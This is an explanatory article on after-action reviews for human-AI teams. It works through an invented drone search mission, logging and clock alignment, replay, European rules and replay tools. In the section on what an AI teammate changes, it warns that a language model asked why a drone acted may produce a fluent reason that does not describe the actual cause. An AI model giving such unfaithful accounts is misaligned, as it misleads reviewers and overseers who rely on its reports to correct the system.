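# Post-task review and explanation for human-AI teams in operational settings

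## What a post-task review is and what changes when a teammate is an AI

A post-task review is a structured discussion, held after a flight, search, operation or shift, in which the people who did the work compare what they intended with what happened, ask why the two differ, and decide what to change. The US Army calls it an after-action review (AAR). Hospitals and airlines usually call it a debrief. *Debriefs* (Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, 2018) lists huddles, hot-washes and post mortems among the other names for it.

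Post-task review developed among people who could question one another. It now has to serve human-AI teams, in which one or more people and one or more AI systems share a task and depend on each other's actions. Most of the older method carries over, but asking an AI teammate "why did you do that?" and building on the answer causes problems.

### Origins and basic questions

Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, trace the review to two earlier practices. The first, which served as a model, was the group interview used by S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian in the Second World War. Marshall found that he could not reconstruct a battle from official records, so he began to gather the participants straight after the fighting and interview them together. The second, which served as a warning, was the "performance critique" of Army exercises before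 the 1970s. Umpires decided who had won a mock battle by weighing such things as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise, and well after the battle ended, the senior umpire lectured the troops on their mistakes. Soldiers doubted the verdicts and resented the lectures.

In 1973 the Army Research Institute fielded a training method for infantry squads that put a telescope on every rifle and a number on every helmet. To "shoot" an opponent, a soldier had to read the number through the telescope, fire a blank and report the number to a controller. The controller's counterpart on the other side then declared the casualty. A successor called REALTRAIN extended the idea to tanks and other arms. These methods gave both sides a record of who had hit whom that did not depend on an umpire's opinion, and in the mid-1970s the Institute based the first after-action reviews on that record.

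*The Role of the After Action Review Leader in REALTRAIN*, an Army-sponsored study from the 1970s, covers 19 of these early reviews and 342 participants. The discussion followed the controllers' log of casualties. For each casualty, the opponent who had hit him explained how he had spotted him and fired. The researchers found that many leaders were used to acting as critics and could not stop, and that their troops either argued or "clammed up". In earlier trials of the training method, 87 percent of participants said they gained something from the review, and 45 percent said they learned much. These figures are soldiers' opinions of their own learning. The Army's early experiments did show that the training programmes worked, but, as Morrison and Meliza point out, nobody tested the review separately from the rest of the training.

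Morrison and Meliza give the review three questions: what happened, why did it happen, and how can the unit improve? The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) has four parts and starts a step earlier:

1. Review what was supposed to occur.
2. Establish what happened, from as many viewpoints as possible.
3. Determine what was right or wrong with it.
4. Determine how to do the task differently next time, and who is responsible for each change.

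The plan comes first because participants need a standard for judging the events. A formal review takes weeks of preparation and, for a platoon, 30 to 45 minutes of discussion. An informal one can happen on the spot. The guide describes a squad leader who goes back over a skirmish using pinecones to represent the soldiers. In both kinds, the leader gets the participants to explain what happened and avoids delivering a critique, on the theory that people remember better what they work out for themselves.

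A team can answer every question in a review and learn nothing. *AARs* (Dotson, 2013) describes a fire crew whose plan was to mop up, which means putting out whatever still smoulders after the main fire. The crew reported that they had mopped up because that was the plan, and that next time they would mop up more. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), whose guidance US fire agencies share, advises crews to spend only about a quarter of the meeting on what they planned and what happened, which leaves most of it for why it happened and what to change.

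The practice spread from the Army to other work in which errors can kill. Allen and colleagues describe airline crews who debrief after flights as part of crew resource management, which trains crews to use all the people, information and equipment available to them. Hospitals borrowed from aviation and the military, hoping to reduce medical errors, and *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, now provides a debriefing tool for medical teams. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center sponsored workshops for fire crews in 2002, according to *After-Action Reviews*, a paper from the US Forest Service. Reviews vary widely in format. After a patient falls, some hospitals hold a "post-fall huddle" in which staff fill in a form aimed at finding the root cause, and the hospital circulates the answers. Firefighters increasingly hold a short,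 undocumented review after every call.

### How much reviews help human teams

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimate the effect of reviews. Both report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the average scores of the groups with and without reviews, divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores spread within a group).

*d* = (average with review − average without review) / standard deviation

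Suppose search teams without reviews take 80 minutes on average to find a missing person, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. A *d* of 0.79 in favour of reviewing would then mean finding the person about 16 minutes sooner. If the standard deviation were 5 minutes, the same *d* would mean finding them only about 4 minutes sooner. An effect size therefore can't be converted into minutes or lives saved without the standard deviation.

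Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli published the first of the two in 2013. They included only sessions in which participants worked things out actively, aimed to improve rather than appraise performance, discussed specific events, and drew on more than one source of information. Across 46 samples from 31 studies, debriefing improved performance (*d* = 0.67). The sessions lasted 18 minutes on average.

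Allen and colleagues repeat this result in its best-known form, that good debriefs improve team effectiveness by 25 percent. The 25 percent appears to be a rise in percentile rank. On a normal curve, a score 0.67 standard deviations above the average sits at about the 75th percentile, 25 points above the middle, and the other pairs of figures in the analysis fit the same conversion (a *d* of 1.20 goes with 38 percent, and a *d* of 0.25 with 10 percent). So an average team that takes up debriefing can hope to overtake about a quarter of its peers, but it should not expect to find people in 25 percent less time.

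The average effect also drops to 0.54 without three studies that reported very large effects, between 2.83 and 4.71. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulated tasks; the six from real work averaged 0.56. Studies that used objective measures of performance averaged 0.58, compared with 1.07 for those that relied on someone's rating. In 29 samples, the researchers compared people with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement could have come from practice rather than debriefing. Practice probably does not explain much of it, though, because the samples with a separate control group showed a slightly larger gain. *Debriefing*, an evidence summary from the Australian Catholic University (ACU), rates the quality of this meta-analysis as modest because it mixes randomised with non-randomised trials and the results vary widely between studies.

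Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, drew on more data, with 61 studies, 107 effect sizes, 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. Their overall *d* of 0.79 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.67, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance. Keiser and Arthur also counted knowledge, teamwork and attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for US child-welfare agencies. ACU rates this second analysis lower than the first. It does not analyze how much the results differ between studies, and its checks for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to go unpublished, were mixed.

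The two analyses differ in places on how to run a review. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found facilitated debriefs about three times as effective as unfacilitated ones, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. Keiser and Arthur, in QIC-WD's account, found that teams reviewing their own teamwork do better when they lead themselves, while individuals do better with an expert. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 2013 analysis found almost no benefit from video and similar aids (0.66 with them, 0.62 without), whereas Keiser and Arthur found reviews particularly effective when they included an objective record. The difference over records matters most for a team with an AI member, because a record may be the only good evidence of what the AI did.

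Both meta-analyses pool studies of human teams, so they give a reason to hold a review after working with an AI system, but they don't estimate how much it will help.

### An invented search mission

In this invented mission, one operator (the person who directs and supervises the AI systems during the task) oversees three AI-guided drones in a 90-minute search for a missing hiker. At minute 41, drone 2 leaves its sector to re-check a heat source that turns out to be a deer. The operator notices at minute 47 and sends the drone back. The team finds the hiker at minute 78 in the sector drone 2 had left.

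The timeline does not establish that the detour delayed the rescue by six minutes. Drone 2 may have been about to search a corner far from the hiker, in which case the detour caused little delay, or the flight out and back may have disrupted its search pattern and caused a delay of more than six minutes. The fact that the heat source was a deer also does not prove that the decision was bad. The same turn at minute 41 would have looked like excellent judgement if the source had been the hiker, so the team has to assess it on what the drone's sensors had registered at the time.

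In a careless review, the team would conclude that drone 2 left its sector because it detected heat, and that the drones should be kept in their sectors. This resembles the example of Dotson's fire crew. The team still wouldn't know why this heat source outweighed the unfinished sector, whether the drone would do the same tomorrow, or why six minutes passed before anyone intervened.

### What an AI teammate changes

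In a REALTRAIN review, the soldier who fired could explain how he had spotted his target. Drone 2 may have no means of explaining its turn. If the team attaches a language model to the mission records, the model will readily produce a reason, which may sound right without describing what caused the turn. People misreport their reasons too. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of research on how teammates understand each other, notes that introspection is not fully reliable. But colleagues have far more practice judging a person's account than a machine's, and a fluent account is not evidence that the machine has access to the cause. Allen and colleagues warn that a bad debrief can reinforce an inaccurate story of the event. An AI's explanation can do the same if nobody checks it against the recordings.

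*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) uses "understands" of an AI agent to refer only to the representations it maintains and the actions it produces, without implying humanlike comprehension. Reviewers can take the same care by writing "drone 2 turned towards the heat source eight seconds after detecting it", which a recording could confirm or refute, rather than "drone 2 thought it had found the hiker", which is a guess about an inner life.

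An AI teammate may also change overnight. Its behaviour depends on its policy, the rule, often learned from data, that turns its observations into actions, and a software update can replace that policy between shifts. People's understanding of the AI changes more slowly. An operator who has learned over twenty missions that the drones chase deer may still expect this after an update has stopped it, or may miss a new habit that the update introduced. If all three drones run the same policy, a weakness found in drone 2 is probably also present in drones 1 and 3, whereas a review of a human team would rarely infer that one member's weakness is shared by the others.

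An AI's mistakes may also differ from a person's. When a person mistakes a deer for a hiker, colleagues can usually recognise the circumstances, such as fatigue late in a shift or a small, blurred image. An AI may fail on an image that any person would find easy, and may do so as readily in the fifth minute as in the eighty-fifth. The operator therefore cannot predict the drones' errors by imagining where a tired human searcher would go wrong. The deer in the invented mission does not show whether the drones' errors differ in this way, since a careful person might also have gone back for a second look.

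The Army's method also relies on participants learning through the discussion. Drone 2 will fly the same way tomorrow unless the discussion leads someone to alter its settings, retrain its policy or write new instructions for it. Lindley and colleagues observe that explanation between people and AI is often one-sided, because the person learns about the AI but the AI keeps no model of the person. So the Army's rule that a review should name who is responsible for each change has to cover people outside the room, often including the developer. Researchers have begun to adapt the format. AAR/AI, for instance, is a seven-step version for assessing an AI agent's decisions. The US Air Force faces the same problem in debriefing flights with drone wingmen.

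Four concepts recur in any such review. The first is the *mental model*, a person's working understanding of how the AI behaves, which the person uses to predict it. A mental model is always a simplification, and it can contain superstition. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* gives the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than they need to. An operator who recalled a drone at every heat alert, because of one deer, might be acquiring a similar habit.

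Teammates have a *shared mental model* when they understand the task and each other's roles similarly enough to anticipate each other. They don't need to know all the same things. When a teammate is an AI, a review can examine whether the operator's expectations matched the AI's actions. For example, if the operator expected each drone to finish its sector but the policy allowed a drone to break off for a strong heat signal, a mismatch existed before take-off.

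*Workload* is the demand of a task relative to a person's mental capacity for it. The same three drones may be a light load for one operator and too much for another, or for the same operator an hour later. High workload could explain why the operator took six minutes to respond to the drone's departure. The display may also have made the departure hard to see, or the operator may have grown confident that the drones didn't need watching.

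That last possibility concerns *reliance*, which is whether a person accepts the AI's output, leaves the AI to act, or steps in. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows the AI where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong, so neither more nor less reliance is always better. Between minutes 41 and 47, the operator was in effect relying on drone 2's decision without noticing that it had made one.

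### The order of the work

Before the drones take off, the team must decide what to *record*, because nobody can later recover a sensor reading that the system never stored. After landing, the reviewers *reconstruct* the mission and pick out the moments worth examining, such as minutes 41 and 47. They then *explain* why the AI acted as it did at those moments, testing any account against the recordings. They also *measure workload*, so that nobody blames the operator for the six minutes without knowing what else needed attention. The team can then *meet* to go over this material. The meeting helps members *learn* where the AI is strong and weak, and so when to rely on it, though they learn this more from many missions than from one. Finally, they *check* on later missions whether the operator and the drones work better together.

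## Deciding before the mission what to record

What to record depends on the questions the reviewers will ask. To examine drone 2's turn at minute 41, they would want at least the following.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The AI's inputs: images, position, battery level, messages | What information did the AI have at that moment? |
| The options it scored, with the scores | How close was the decision, and what came second? |
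| The action it chose, and the movement that followed | Did the drone carry out what its software selected? |
| Its confidence in what it had detected | Was the detection firm or marginal? |
| Software version and settings | Which policy made the decision, and will the same one fly tomorrow? |
| The operator's commands, with times of sending and arrival | What had the operator asked for? |
| The contents of the operator's screen | Could the operator have seen the drone leave its sector? |
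| Speech, on the radio and in the room | What else was the operator dealing with? |
| The environment: weather, terrain, true positions of people and animals | Did the AI's inputs match the actual conditions? |

Drone 2's log entry for the decision might look like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "time": "41:09",
  "event": "replan",
  "options": {"re-check heat source": 0.62,
              "continue sector": 0.58},
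  "chosen": "re-check heat source",
  "confidence_person": 0.55,
  "software": "4.2.1"
}
```

Re-checking scored only 0.04 higher than continuing, so a small change in the drone's settings might have kept it in its sector. The drone would have made the same turn if the scores had been 0.95 and 0.20, so a log of chosen actions alone would not distinguish a close decision from a clear one. Some AI systems do not produce scores. A decision tree reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, so its log should contain the branch it followed. For an agent built on a language model, the log should contain the full text it received, the tools it called and the text it produced.

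The confidence of 0.55 is useful only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 55 percent of the detections it marks 0.55 are people. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers for a confidence measure. It also asks them to make the system check whether its inputs lie within the conditions they designed it for, and to record the result. If the developers trained drone 2's detector on summer woodland, a recorded warning that the drone was flying over snow would give reviewers a reason to distrust the 0.55.

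Even a complete log of the drone would not explain why the operator took six minutes to intervene. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and unresolved misunderstandings. The usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not capture these causes. EASA's guidance similarly says that, for accident investigations, the recorder may have to capture voices and images of the user's workstation to establish when cooperation with the AI broke down.

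The recordings also have to come from more than one place. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, has drafted one for recording systems on new types of aircraft, including drones. According to Unmanned Airspace, the draft covers the aircraft, the command link and the control station. With only the aircraft's recorder, a team could not tell whether the operator never sent an order or the link lost it. Under EASA's guidance, recording should start automatically, no later than the AI system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates.

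### Fixed intervals or events

A recorder can store a snapshot at fixed intervals or log an event only when something changes. At ten snapshots a second, a 90-minute mission produces 54,000 snapshots per drone, most of them nearly identical. But the snapshots capture gradual changes, such as a drift off course, and nobody has to guess beforehand which changes will matter. An event log is far shorter and easier to read, but it omits whatever its designers did not define as an event.

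*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes an event log. In its testbed, a person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together in the video game Minecraft. The agent can gather materials but cannot place blocks, so it depends on the person to build. Logging starts when both have joined the game and ends when the mission succeeds or fails. The log is a file in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields like those in the entry above. Each event has a timestamp and a description of the agents, including their positions, what they are carrying, and whether they are mining, crafting or idle.

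The researchers recorded events rather than regular pairs of observations and actions because the resulting file is easier to analyse, including for the question-answering tool they built on it. The agent follows a decision tree with five phases, which depend on how much of the house is complete. With every event, the testbed saves the current phase, the active branches and the selected node. If the agent kept chopping wood when the person already had enough for the whole house, a reviewer could use the saved phase and node to find which part of the tree produced this behaviour, which they couldn't identify from the actions alone.

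Besides events, the testbed records continuous video from the person's viewpoint, the agent's viewpoint and above. Gu and colleagues had planned a user study but not yet run it, so their paper shows how to build such a log but not that it improves a review. Logging is also easier in Minecraft than in a real search, because one server holds the entire state of the world, while a drone team has no such record of where the hiker really was.

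Event logs can easily miss things that fail to happen. Between minutes 41 and 47, the important fact was that the operator did not react, but a log that records only commands would have a gap there. The draft European standard for AI logs, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. Similarly, the drones could log an entry whenever one of them has been outside its sector for 60 seconds without an acknowledgement from the operator. They should also log a regular "still recording" entry so that reviewers can tell a quiet period from a failed recorder.

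The search team would do best with an event log for decisions and commands, a snapshot of position and battery level every second or so, and full-rate sensor data for a minute or two around each event. The drone can capture this sensor data by continually overwriting a short buffer and saving its contents when an event occurs.

### Getting the clocks to agree

Suppose the operator's console contains an order, sent at 41:03, telling drone 2 to fly lower, and the drone's log contains the replanning entry shown earlier, stamped 41:09. Because the entry looks like a response to the order, the reviewers might conclude that the order forced the drone to replan, that the new path took it out of its sector, and that operators should stop changing a drone's height mid-search.

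But the drone's clock was 8 seconds fast:

true time = stamped time − clock error = 41:09 − 0:08 = 41:01

The drone replanned two seconds before the operator sent the order, so the order cannot have caused the replanning. The correction does not identify the cause, but it keeps the team from blaming the operator and adopting a pointless rule.

A typical quartz clock might gain or lose 20 parts per million, which is about 1.7 seconds a day but only a tenth of a second in 90 minutes. An 8-second error therefore probably existed before take-off, and comparing the clocks on the ground would have revealed it. Satellite navigation gives drones very accurate time, but the logging software may use the onboard computer's clock instead, or may timestamp an entry when writing it to disk rather than when the event happens. GPS time runs 18 seconds ahead of civil time because it doesn't include leap seconds,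 so two accurate devices can still record different times.

To measure the error, the console and the drone can exchange a pair of messages and note four times:

- *t*₁, when the console sends its message, by the console's clock
- *t*₂, when the drone receives it, by the drone's clock
- *t*₃, when the drone replies, by the drone's clock
- *t*₄, when the console receives the reply, by the console's clock

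clock error = [(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)] / 2

Suppose the console sends a message at 10:00.0, the drone records its arrival as 10:08.2 and its own reply as 10:08.3, and the reply reaches the console at 10:00.5. The estimated error is (8.2 + 7.8) / 2 = 8.0 seconds. The formula assumes that both messages take equally long. They spent 0.4 seconds in transit altogether, so even if one took nearly all of that time, the estimate would be wrong by no more than 0.2 seconds. Reviewers could therefore put events two seconds apart in order, but they would have to leave open the order of events a tenth of a second apart.

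The team should repeat the measurement during the flight and keep the results beside the original timestamps, without overwriting them. It should also make the drone log the arrival of every order. The log would then have shown the order to fly lower reaching drone 2 at about 41:11 by the drone's own clock, after the replanning at 41:09, and readers could have seen the right sequence without correcting any timestamps. The connection would be clearer still if the team numbered each order and stored with each replanning the number of the order that prompted it, if any.

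### What an exact replay requires

For most reviews, a replay means synchronised video, maps and log entries that the team can pause and search. In a more ambitious exact replay, engineers rerun the drone's software on the recorded inputs and check that it makes the same decisions. If it does, they can inspect internal values that nobody logged during the flight.

To rerun a drone's decision, reviewers need the same software, including the policy's learned parameters and every setting. They also need to start it in the same internal state, because a drone that had already dismissed two heat sources may treat a third differently. Finally, they need the sensor input exactly as the policy received it. Compressed video may look the same to a person, but compression alters pixel values, and if two options scored 0.62 and 0.58, a small alteration could reverse the decision.

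Some policies choose partly at random, for instance to break ties or vary a search pattern. Software usually generates its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed yields the same sequence, so the engineers need the seed to reproduce those choices. If several parts of the program draw from the same sequence, the engineers also need the order of the draws.

The recorder must keep the order and timing in which each component received its messages, because a small difference in timing can change a decision. Suppose the drone's planner runs once a second and uses whatever has arrived by then. If a heat detection arrives just after the planner runs, it isn't used until the next run, by which time the drone has moved. The Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robotics software, can store messages in "bag" files and play them back, but a busier or faster computer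 can still change which messages arrive in time. A different processor may also round numbers differently during playback.

The team can find out whether exact replay works by trying it on a short test flight. If the rerun departs from the logged actions, reviewers cannot treat the rest of the rerun as a record of what the drone did. Exact replay may also become impossible later, for example if the AI runs on a supplier's servers and the supplier retires the version used on the mission. A team facing that risk should log the options and scores during the mission, because it may not be able to recompute them later.

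### What recording costs

A thermal camera that produces 640 by 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel and 30 images a second, generates about 20 megabytes a second, or roughly 106 gigabytes per drone over 90 minutes. Compressed video at 5 megabits a second would take 3.4 gigabytes, and an event log of 2,000 entries at a kilobyte each would take 2 megabytes. Sending the raw images would need a link of about 160 megabits a second, which many field radios cannot provide. The drones can store the images on board and transmit only the event log, so the log would survive if a drone crashed or the team could not recover it.

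Secrecy also affects what a military team should record. In *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025) discuss uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones. They warn that an adversary could intercept encrypted data now and decrypt it once quantum computers are powerful enough, and they recommend encryption designed to resist this. They also want the commander and the specialists who carry out after-action studies to have access to the data. Each additional person with access makes the data harder to keep secret, so the team should decide before the mission who will attend the review and what they may see. Labelling the data when the system creates it, as US defence guidance recommends, makes it easier to show each person only what they are allowed to see.

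A civilian search produces personal data instead: images of the hiker and passers-by, the operator's voice, and everything on the operator's screen. Heart-rate and other physiological sensors would add health data. Operators who expect a manager to use the recordings against them may also talk less during the mission. EASA notes that official safety investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to establish individual responsibility, and a team can apply the same limit to how it uses its own recordings.

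A supplier may regard its policy's scores as a trade secret, or deliver logs in a format that only its own engineers can read. The team should object before signing the contract. It could borrow wording from EASA's guidance, which calls for timely and complete access to the data, and for the tools and documentation to convert it into a form people can analyse. If the supplier still refuses, the team can install its own recorder to capture everything that enters and leaves the AI system. Reviewers could then establish what drone 2 did, but they would have much weaker evidence of why.

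### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The device would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. They argued that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. According to the University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, the device is called "ethical" because the project behind it considers it irresponsible to deploy social robots, those that interact with people, without a recorder. The device does not judge the robot's conduct.

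According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the project built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, and then drafted an open standard. The draft covers sensor readings, movements and control decisions, but leaves open how much to record about the human side of the interaction. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, by Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, proposed experiments to find out what data on human-robot interaction an accident investigator would need. A search team could use the recorder design, but it should check what "internal status" includes, because a recorder that stored only "re-checking heat source" would leave out the scores.

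IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses transparency more broadly. It distinguishes five audiences: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each, it defines testable levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5. A buyer can therefore require a high level for investigators and a lower one for the public. The standard helps buyers write such requirements, but the team still has to specify which fields the drone will log and how often.

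### What European rules require

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor its operation. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers have a similar six-month minimum.

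These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

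The Act also gives no specific guidance on which data to log, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. Some compliance guides list minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result, but the Act requires these only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, intends its draft logging standard to supply the detail. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the final version in May 2027. The draft interprets traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Drone 2 could easily pass that test. If the approved policy allows a drone to leave its sector for a strong heat signal, its turn at minute 41 followed the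 policy, and the log could show this without containing the scores that a review needs.

In civil aviation, the Act's requirements take effect through aviation law, which EASA is now adapting. Its concept paper comes much closer to the needs of a review. It asks developers to build in a way to record, and later retrieve, whatever data people will need afterwards to explain what the AI did and how it and the user interacted. The details depend on the purpose:

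- For an operator's own safety monitoring, the data must reveal when the system departed from its expected behaviour and how seriously, and allow reviewers to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. It must also support the study of trends over many flights. The recorder need not survive a crash.
- For the developer's continuing safety assessment, the same kind of data should show, for example, whether conditions in service have drifted away from those the developer assumed.
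- For an accident investigation, the data must also show when cooperation between the user and the AI deteriorated. An airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that holds its contents for long periods without power.

A post-task review most resembles the operator's own monitoring, so a team can meet its needs without buying a crash-proof recorder.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA published Issue 2 in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026, according to its paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and operations in which the human user may be absent. Consultation on it closed on 12 August. EASA is developing binding rules separately. It proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026.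 As of September, it had not published its responses or a planned second proposal applying the specifications to particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Until those rules arrive, a drone team that wants scores, screen images and synchronised clocks will have to write them into its own contracts and procedures.

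## Reconstructing the mission and choosing which decisions to review

After the drones land, the search team has a log from each drone, another from the operator's console, audio, and a video of the operator's screen. The reviewers have to merge these into one timeline, play it back, and pick the few decisions they have time to discuss.

### Building one timeline

The reviewers first convert every timestamp to the same clock, using the clock errors they measured during the flight. They also check that positions agree, because the operator's map and the drone's software may place the sector boundary differently. Then they group the entries that describe the same event. For example, the order to fly lower is recorded in both the console's log and drone 2's.

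When two records disagree, the timeline should keep both. Suppose drone 2's log shows it inside its sector while a separate tracker shows it outside. The drone may have been flying with an old boundary file, and a reviewer who changed the log to match the tracker would remove the evidence of this.

A merged timeline can still mislead if it mixes viewpoints. The entry "at 40:53 drone 2 detected a deer" combines something the drone registered with something people learned six minutes later. Separate columns prevent this:

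| Time | What was true | What drone 2 registered | What the operator saw or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40:53 | A deer stands outside the sector | Heat source, 0.55 confidence that it is a person | An alert appears on the screen; no sign that the operator read it |
| 41:01 | Drone 2 turns towards the deer | Re-check 0.62, continue 0.58 | No command or remark |
| 41:03 | Drone 2 is still inside its sector | Order to fly lower arrives | Sends that order |
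| 41:40 | Drone 2 crosses the boundary | Position outside the sector | The drone's icon crosses a line on the map; no reaction |
| 47:05 | Drone 2 is circling the deer | Order to return arrives | Notices the drone, sees the deer, sends the drone back |

Reviewers should fill in the "true" column last and leave it blank where they don't know. Their only evidence about the deer is the close-up images. They don't know where the hiker was at minute 41, because lost people walk and the hiker may have entered drone 2's sector after the drone left.

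The operator's column is the hardest to fill in, because a screen recording shows only what the operator could have seen. A command, a spoken remark or an acknowledged alert is better evidence of what they did see. The order at 41:03 shows that the operator was dealing with drone 2 just after it turned, but the drone was still in its sector, so nothing on the map looked wrong. The reviewers can also ask the operator what they saw, preferably before showing the replay, since knowing the outcome changes what people remember.

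If several people took part, each needs a column that separates what they saw from what they heard from a colleague. In a 2020 US Army trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers controlled armed robotic vehicles, with an operator and a gunner in each crew. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that gunners considered the vehicle's self-driving problematic although they had not used it. The researchers suggest that the gunners may have picked up this opinion from the operators, in which case a reviewer who counted both as witnesses would count the operators' experience twice.

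### Replay tools for mixed teams

At Fort Carson, the researchers had gunnery scores, questionnaires, audio from inside the vehicles and after-action reviews. One crew scored 299 points over seven firing exercises, while the other three scored between 600 and 685. The scores showed where that crew had failed, and the review helped identify why. The crew had been slow both to find its targets and to engage them. The reviews also helped explain why soldiers distrusted the vehicles. The soldiers worried about safety and reliability, and the systems may not have made clear what had gone wrong when they failed.

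Brewer and colleagues concluded that reviews needed to include data from the robotic vehicles, and planned to use a tool called Global After-Action Review Technology in later trials. The tool replays a mission from above and overlays each vehicle's planned path, its manoeuvres and the crew's use of technology. The planned path is particularly useful because it lets a reviewer see whether a vehicle strayed from its plan or followed a bad one. The Fort Carson trial did not test the tool.

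A related Army toolkit, T-CAT, can be used both during a mission and afterwards. *Assessing Human-Autonomy Teams* (Brewer, 2023) describes how it synchronises what the people sensed with what the autonomous systems sensed, and lets users mark events as they occur. A search team could easily copy the event marking. If an operator pressed a "look at this later" button, reviewers would have a decision point that no log of commands would contain. T-CAT also includes models that estimate overall team effectiveness, but the presentation gives no test of their accuracy.

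Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) tested a replay tool in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*. In the study, 66 people each supervised two simulated ground vehicles searching rough terrain. The vehicles drove themselves but stopped at some hazards and requested help. They also flagged target objects, sometimes wrongly, and the person had to correct the mistakes while counting objects in photographs as a distraction. The simulation paused five times per run to test situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next.

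After the first run, an experimenter reviewed the same four moments with every participant, in one of three formats. Some participants saw the spectator interface, a replay in which coloured outlines showed whether a vehicle was driving itself, slowing, stopped or under human control. It also highlighted hazards and displayed the participant's steering and braking. Others watched a plain screen recording, and the rest heard a spoken description. Everyone then did a second run on a new map.

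| Review format | Average improvement in performance | Average improvement in situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Spectator interface | 24% | 19% |
| Screen recording | 16% | 9.7% |
| Spoken description | 20% | 20% |

Neither set of differences was statistically significant, and for situation awareness the spoken description did as well as the interface. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the interface improved awareness more. That claim depends on the 28 people who started below average, whose awareness improved by 72 percent with the interface, 22 percent with the recording and 42 percent with the description. With only about nine people per format, this difference was not significant either (*p* = 0.10). The performance score is also hard to interpret, because the published formula adds a time, where less is better, to a count of correct decisions, where more is better.

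Participants performed better overall on the second run, but Dallas and colleagues had no group that skipped the review, so practice could explain the gain. The experimenter also told everyone what they should have done at each moment. The study therefore provides little evidence about the kind of replay the search team needs, one that reviewers use to work out for themselves what happened. Other evidence is also limited. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* examined 91 studies and notes that the technology is usually a side issue in them.

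### Ways to choose

A team returning from a real mission has to choose which moments to review, possibly from hundreds, whereas the experimenters in the spectator study knew beforehand which four to show. In *Intelligent After-Action Review Support Tools for Large Team Training*, Ramachandran and Jensen warn that the volume of data from a simulation can overwhelm instructors, and they recommend tools to process it. Some tools can also direct reviewers' attention. The spectator system used in the 2025 study has event notifiers and cameras that automatically follow key events, according to the Automotive Research Center's *After Action Reviews with a Virtual Spectator System*. Whoever defines a "key event" then decides much of what the team will discuss, so the team should know the definition.

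Reviewing only the decisions that the operator overrode can miss others that need review. Overrides are easy to find in a log, and each one contains a real disagreement, but operators can override only what they notice. They notice less when heavily loaded, so this rule may find the fewest decisions in the part of the mission that most needs examining. Operators may also override out of habit. At Fort Carson, soldiers chose to do many tasks manually even after substantial training, and a list of their interventions would have reflected their caution more than the vehicles' mistakes.

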